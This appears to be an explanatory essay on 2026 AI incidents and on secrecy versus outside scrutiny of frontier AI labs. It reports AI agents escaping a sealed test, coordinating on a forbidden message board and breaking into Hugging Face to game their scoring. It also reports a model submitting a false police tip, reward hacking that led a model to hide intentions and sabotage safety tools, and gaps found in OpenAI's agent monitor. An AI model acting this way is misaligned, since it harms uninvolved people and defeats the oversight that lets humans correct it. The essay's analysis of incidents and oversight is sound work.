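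Explaining the effect required access to the model's internals. In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's activations and traced much of the bad behavior to an internal pattern associated with villainous characters. Outside researchers have done similar work on models whose internals they can examine. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could not have run that experiment, because the service does not give access to activations.

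### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July 2026 its security staff, using AI tools, noticed an intruder in its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company told users that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

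The intruders were OpenAI's. The company had been giving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, a difficult test of hacking skill on computers that it believed were sealed off from the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's report shows how much its staff knew at each stage:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
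|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to agents taking the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut that system down |
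| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notice the rogue agent until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

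The first evidence that agents were getting around their restrictions dates from May, and the correct explanation of the intrusion dates from July 20. Hugging Face's users learned of the intrusion on July 16 and of its cause on July 21. OpenAI had all the logs, so secrecy toward outsiders does not explain why it took so long. The company said that in early July the importance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents, although responders had known about the board since June 27. It conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. This resembles compartmentalization, but the same thing would happen if busy people failed to pass on an odd finding, even with no rule against sharing.

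On July 17, Hugging Face had traces of the intruder, including the address of an OpenAI system, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing. Neither company recognized the connection until they compared their findings three days later. At Oak Ridge, too, people in separate places had known facts that together revealed the danger, but there the Army had forbidden them to talk.

OpenAI's public silence after the July 5 discovery may have delayed other AI companies in checking their own tests. On July 6 it privately told the maker of the affected software about a flaw the agents had found, but it did not announce that a large number of agents had been cooperating without permission. If it had, the other companies would have had reason to check two weeks earlier than they did.

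### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two employees of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning about what to do next.

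They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received an impossible task, which neither OpenAI nor the test's creators had intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined anyway, partly because the results might help the other agents.

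The investigation also corrected the first account of the motive. The Decoder reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. METR found that they could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. A developer who accepted the first account might only have guarded its answers better. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did on its servers, but nobody could have learned why without OpenAI's transcripts.

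OpenAI limited METR's investigation. METR looked almost entirely at one week in July. It did not examine the agents' earlier behavior in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere in the company. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report said so. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

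The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They had planned to stay for two days, but after they found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, which led them to revise the report substantially. The published account would have been less accurate if the investigation had ended after the first visit.

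METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It depends on companies' willingness to give it access, and it admitted that fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators had affected some judgment calls in the drafting. METR stands by its conclusions, and much of what it published is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers cannot know what a less dependent investigator would have written.

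OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the exact instructions the agents had received, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's earlier account.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for the same problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, two days after the announcement. Staff searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. By July 24 they had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Across six runs, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during tests that Anthropic and its contractor had both believed were sealed off. Anthropic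 began notifying the organizations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic already had the transcripts, so secrecy had not hidden the incidents from it. News from another company prompted it to search them, and finding the incidents took about a day. Among the AI incidents of 2026, this is the best evidence that one developer's openness speeds up discovery by another.

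Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a fourth incident, dating from January. Preparing for an outside review by METR led to its discovery in August, when employees gathering transcripts to share found a set that the search had left out. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

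In a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Casar, some members of Congress complained that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic had not given them information they had asked for.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At that rate, an outside tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once, and few outsiders could afford that many.

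However, the right test can make such behavior much easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. On August 4, the institute reported that the model had gone beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, 13 runs would give the same 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Anthropic followed up with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

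The two rates measure different things, since the institute counted any unsanctioned action with real-world effects and Anthropic counted only break-ins. Even so, the institute's result shows that outside testers with the right access can find in a few dozen runs what a company might overlook in thousands. It also shows a drawback of such testing, since the exercise affected people who had no part in it.

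### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact details blank. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

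The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, including both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. The tip was in the website's records throughout, but it looked like any other anonymous spam, and only Anthropic had the transcript that showed where it came from. No harm seems to have resulted, but if the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false.

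Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of unwanted behavior on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had done very little harm, and it left out the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are sensible reasons, but without the names readers can't check how much harm the models did. The public can judge the Philadelphia case better than the others because the police issued their own statement.

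### What developers found first and the public missed

Companies have also discovered failures that outsiders could hardly have found. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with a model trained on real programming tasks from Claude's development, which nobody outside the company had. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic's paper traced the behavior to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a good score by cheating. Betley's group had used examples designed to be harmful, and Anthropic's experiment extended that work to ordinary training.

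Anthropic has also published case studies of AI agents altering records, concealing a code change and mislabeling a transcript, so that other developers can test for the same faults. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in its models, according to the Associated Press. This is a much better record than 3M's decades of silence about PFAS in human blood. But the companies still decide what to publish and when. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim announced it, and Anthropic published its assessment of the UK institute's findings on Mythos 5 more than two months after the institute published them.

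Releasing a model widely exposes some faults quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company's own tests had not stopped the release, but users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation. Emergent misalignment was harder to notice because a user had to retrain the model and then ask it about something unrelated to the training. Failures that appear once in thousands of runs, or only when an agent works for days without supervision, are also unlikely to come up in ordinary use. A company that does not release a model therefore loses a check that works well for obvious faults but less well for rare ones.

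### Why nobody can count the undisclosed failures

Public lists of AI incidents depend on what somebody has already published. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated September 1, when the January incident was still unknown to the public. It covers events from April to July that Anthropic had announced on July 30. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted companies to log such cases systematically. Without such logs, investigators may find no record of a failure.

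Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from two independent searches. If one finds *a* cases, another finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. This formula is unreliable for Anthropic's break-ins because the searches were not independent. Anthropic knew of four break-ins when it began its wide search, which found the same four, so the formula gives a total of four, with none still hidden. But the staff designed the second search after studying those four incidents, so both searches could have missed a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic also counted only incidents of similar or greater severity, and a month later it disclosed a number of less serious cases.

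Outsiders can't apply even this rough method to the industry as a whole, because they have no second list to compare with what the companies announce. The number of incidents a company has published is a poor guide to how safe its models are. Anthropic appears so often in this history partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. Another company could have had more failures and reported none, either because it chose not to or because it never searched.

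## Ways to examine secret AI work, and the case for keeping it secret

Outsiders can learn about undisclosed failures only if AI companies publish more or give more people access. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wants thousands of outside researchers to have access to the strongest models. Others fear that this would help criminals, spies and rival companies. In 2026, companies and governments tried arrangements between these two positions, most of which give access to very few people.

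### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He put his shares at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing the company. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he now leads, gives his case against secrecy. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train it by the end of the decade.

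Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it, and he expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer. They would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a shutdown, and they would need fewer staff because AI would do much of the research. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest models could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks even selfish leaders would tell the president, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Leaders would also see each outside expert they brought in as another possible source of leaks.

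The people in this group would also have reasons to prefer certain answers. Kokotajlo imagines a redesign that would probably let staff read a model's high-level thoughts, but would take time and money and produce a weaker system. Leaders who had approved the existing methods would want to believe that those methods worked. Kokotajlo compares this with the wartime physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, and expects the arguments inside an AGI project to involve fewer calculations and more speculation than theirs did.

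Finally, the group might not be able to see what had gone wrong. Some training failures make a model misbehave openly, so engineers can fix it, but others make it try to hide the problem. Kokotajlo argues that once a company has given its models wide access to its own systems, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. He concludes that the most likely result is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals that the people in charge believe is safe. Even if its goals were right, those people would hold unprecedented power.

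The earlier cases support much of what Kokotajlo says about small groups. The RBMK's designers explained the flaw in the rods and then persuaded themselves that it would never matter. But those cases offer no guide to AI systems that might hide their own failures, because fallout cannot deliberately evade detection. AI research offers some evidence of this risk, since Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested. Recognizing a test is far from planning to deceive, though, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left written reasoning that investigators could read. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not confident in his argument and was even less sure of his remedies.

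### Ten thousand researchers

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and reporting rules that would make the promise hard to break. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would publish the best results of the models it used internally and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all of those models. It would also publish a *safety case* (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The public could comment on the safety case, and employees could criticize it online without asking permission.

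The number of researchers matters most for rare failures. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing behavior as rare as the break-ins Anthropic found in its records. Ten thousand researchers would need only seven runs each, while two or three visitors could hardly attempt so many. The researchers would still have to choose the right kind of task, and someone would have to read the results. Kokotajlo guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

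A group that large would not keep a secret for long. If each researcher had a one in ten thousand chance of leaking something in a given year, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would. Kokotajlo accepts that rivals and criminals would learn some things sooner. He would not give anyone the model's weights, which a thief would need to run a copy.

He used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would intensify the competition, and that the winner would be whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. He now believes that companies are already racing about as hard as they can, so news of a rival's progress would make little difference. He also expects the Chinese government to find out regardless of what the American public is told. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet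 Union. (The War Department did brief a few congressional leaders in 1944.) He had also assumed that it would be enough for good people to build AGI first, but now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

Replying on an online forum to Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader doubted that publicity would spread power more widely. The reader argued that whoever chose the AI's goals would hold the power, and that a president who learned of the project could take it over. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's hopes for democratic control, but it doesn't address his claim that more people would find more faults.

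### What secrecy protects

The most immediate reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. This is a reason to give a new model to selected users before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It is also a reason to withhold the details of a fault until someone has repaired it, a practice that even the Defense Science Board's critics of classification accepted.

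A company can close a criminal's account, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways of stealing them, and recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access. This kind of compartmentalization makes sense for weights. Someone checking a company's safety claims often needs to query a model or read its records, but seldom needs a copy of the weights.

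The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about racing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down for safety, but one whose rivals are close behind may not dare to. Publishing code or scientific methods helps rivals keep up, and publishing what a model can do may too. But Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good, and that most openness was probably good in the short term.

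He had earlier worked out a simple model of such a race with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Suppose that two teams know each other's strength and each can gain speed by giving up safety. The leader is ahead by Δ and picks a level of safety S, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. A number *e* measures how much each team would hate to see the other succeed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The follower can win only by accepting a level of safety below S − Δ. If it holds back, the outcome is worth S × (1 − *e*) to it. It will therefore hold back only if:

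S ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

With an illustrative lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader can take enough precautions to have a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If openness cuts the lead in half, that chance falls to 20 percent. Kokotajlo would answer that the leads are already so small, and the rivalry so strong, that there is little safety left to lose. The model also assumes that each team knows how safe its own work is. The Bravo task force and the RBMK's designers did not know, and outsiders might have told them.

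Secrecy also protects research funding. A company that reveals its methods lets competitors use them for free, and its investors may then be less willing to fund the next model. Even the news that a method works helps rivals, who can stop wondering whether to try it. Kokotajlo thinks that company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate these harms, because foreign spies will probably learn the main facts anyway.

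All of these arguments are strongest for keeping weights, training methods and unrepaired faults secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a model broke out of a test, how often this happened or whom it affected. An AI company can usually publish such facts without revealing the rest, just as the AEC could have published a map of Bravo's fallout.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Kokotajlo's comparison with the Manhattan Project holds in some respects. In both cases, a few insiders judge the hazards of their own work, and the danger can reach people who have no part in it. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that change the drawbacks of secrecy.

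A nuclear test took months to prepare, and after the Yucca test American physicists waited four years for another chance to measure the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (EMP). A company can run an AI model thousands of times in an afternoon. Missing data explain much of the delay in discovering the effects of EMP and iodine, but they are a poorer excuse for overlooking a fault in a model. Theft is also more serious for AI because models are easy to copy. After Klaus Fuchs passed on what he knew about the bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories, whereas a thief with a model's weights could run it on rented computers.

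Private companies lead the work on AI, so 3M and DuPont may be closer precedents than the AEC. A company's secrets are harder to keep than classified ones because employees can take what they know to a new job, but no official is responsible for reviewing the company's secrets for release.

Unlike the faults of a nuclear weapon, some AI failures appear only when many members of the public use a model in ways its makers did not expect, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Keeping such a model inside the company delays the discovery, even if every employee is honest and well informed. But when a fault is discovered through wide use, users suffer from it first. Similarly, the C8 Science Panel could link PFOA to disease because tens of thousands of people had been drinking it.

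Bethe could also use known physical laws to rule out atmospheric ignition on paper. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training. A few excellent researchers cannot settle that question by calculation, so AI companies need outside testers more than the Berkeley physicists did. Because of these differences from nuclear weapons, AI companies have a stronger case for keeping weights secret but a weaker one for keeping failures secret.

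### Eight arrangements compared

In the earlier cases, secrecy let errors go uncorrected, kept out specialists, left exposed people without warnings, forced outsiders to argue without data and allowed organizations to judge their own hazards. None of the current arrangements for examining AI addresses all five problems:

| Arrangement | Who sees the work | What the public usually cannot see | Internal or classified use | Problems it could reduce |
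|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Government evaluators | Methods and many results | Classified testing possible; internal models only if the company submits them | Missing specialists, self-judgment |
| Researchers inside the company | A few invited experts | Whatever the company deletes | Internal | Uncorrected errors, self-judgment |
| Safety cases | Company reviewers, or everyone if published | Much of the evidence | Can cover internal use | Uncorrected errors; arguing without data, if published |
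| Protected flaw reporting | Anyone who can use the model | Flaws awaiting repair | Neither, in most cases | Missing specialists, uncorrected errors |
| Whistleblower protection | Officials and senior colleagues | Usually the report itself | Internal; separate channels for classified work | Missing warnings |
| California's SB 53 | The public sees safety plans; state officials see incident reports | Incident details and trade secrets | Internal | Missing warnings, self-judgment |
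| New York's RAISE Act | The public sees safety plans; a state office sees incident reports | Incident details and trade secrets | Mainly internal risks covered by the plans | Missing warnings, self-judgment |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Most of each model report | Some internal risks; not military use | Self-judgment, uncorrected errors |

### Government testers

In May 2026 CAISI, a US government testing center, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, evaluators can examine models before and after release. Companies may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across the government can take part, including in classified settings.

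This could solve a problem much like the one at Oak Ridge. A government weapons scientist may know which questions would reveal a dangerous ability, but may not be free to tell the company why. In a classified test, the scientist can put those questions to the model directly. The company may then learn only that something needs fixing, and the public may learn nothing.

The government has also kept its own plans secret. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the framework, what the tests would measure or when they would begin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished a month later. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's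 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents. Officials may have good reasons to withhold particular test questions, but those reasons hardly apply to a starting date.

Another worry is the testing center's independence. The center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This matters because political superiors may dislike a finding for reasons unrelated to safety, as the AEC's history suggests. Government testers can still be open when their governments allow it, as the UK AI Security Institute was about Claude Mythos 5's hacking exercise.

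### Three weeks inside OpenAI

On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face break-in, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research began testing the system that watches OpenAI's own agents for misbehavior. They wrote in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) that they could read the company's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Rein and Kaufman found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor.

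Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes three versions of the findings: a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, a 38-page version for the leaders of METR and Redwood, with OpenAI's deletions, and a brief public account. OpenAI could delete whatever it judged confidential, so METR's leaders received less than their own employee had helped write, and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. In its separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR could at least tell readers that the unmarked deletions did not matter to its conclusions.

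Some of the deletions were sensible, because instructions for escaping a monitor could help someone do it. OpenAI says it has repaired the faults that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the repairs. The exercise described the system as it stood on or before July 21, and the public read about it on October 22. Findings from a single visit quickly go out of date at a company that changes its systems every few weeks.

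OpenAI has since arranged longer visits. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, pledged in September to admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

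Apollo has better terms than METR had in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how a deletion weakens its report. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and he thought it looked much like a contractor's work.

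Other companies have promised outside reviews too. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an AI safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. The six have now agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and has no stated deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays may also hesitate to anger it, as has happened in financial auditing. OpenAI has supported a California bill that might help by setting standards for AI auditors.

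### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for documents it thinks companies should be required to prepare before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. A safety case prepared during training could therefore cover a model that is never released to customers.

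Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and so missed serious dangers. The engineers behind the RBMK could have written a reassuring safety case in 1984 for much the same reason.

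Outsiders can guard against this if they can compare the argument with the facts. In early 2026 Rein spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, which the company had described in a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. He found new weaknesses, but METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the report's main claims. The public could not inspect the systems, but it could read the company's argument and an outsider's judgment of it. A similar review could have supplied the missing comparison between Longmire's theory of EMP and the secret test data.

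### Reporting flaws

Researchers who use only the public version of a model may find that the company's terms of service forbid the tests they want to run, and the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed borrowing a practice from computer security, where companies often invite outsiders to report weaknesses.

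Longpre's group wants AI companies to accept reports of many kinds of flaws and to promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form so that the company could reproduce it. A coordination center would then pass the report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. The center could share the report privately at first to give companies time to fix the flaw.

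Such a center might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI told one software maker about a flaw that its agents had exploited but did not warn other AI companies. The proposal does much less for models that outsiders cannot use, because it would protect someone who finds a fault in a public chatbot but would not let anyone test a research prototype.

### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people who can warn others about a secret model. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information,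 and did not connect the firings to METR. It said its decision followed "a thorough investigation," in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The former employees wrote that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

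California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not clearly protect conversations with the press or an outside group such as METR. It also does little for an engineer in another department who happens to notice something strange, as a visitor to Oak Ridge noticed the bottles.

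Federal law gives intelligence employees and contractors protected ways to report concerns about classified work to inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. They can lose that protection, and may face prosecution, if they tell the public. These channels could correct an error inside a program, but would not by themselves warn the people exposed to it. They would also be less useful in Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the president is already a party to the secret.

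### Disclosure laws

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The plans must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The office, unlike the public, can therefore learn about models that a company has not released.

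Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through the state's open-records law, but the office must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions. METR had no right to describe the redactions in its account of OpenAI's monitor.

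The definition of an incident leaves gaps. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control. It also covers a model's deception when that deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue over whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualified, and the false police tip in Philadelphia almost certainly did not. A reporting deadline also helps only after someone recognizes an incident, and in June OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue.

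New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires companies to publish safety plans but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and oversee developers. A faster report to a second state could help officials warn people, but a company would still have to notice the incident first.

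Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models before putting it on the market, and in many cases must have outside evaluators test it. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The public may see only summaries. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

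The AI Act mostly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so it may largely not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. It also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. OpenAI (2026) announced in May how it would meet both the Californian and the European requirements. The plan, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies its risk process to released models and only "in some cases" to models in internal use, for the risk that they will get around oversight. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was in internal use.
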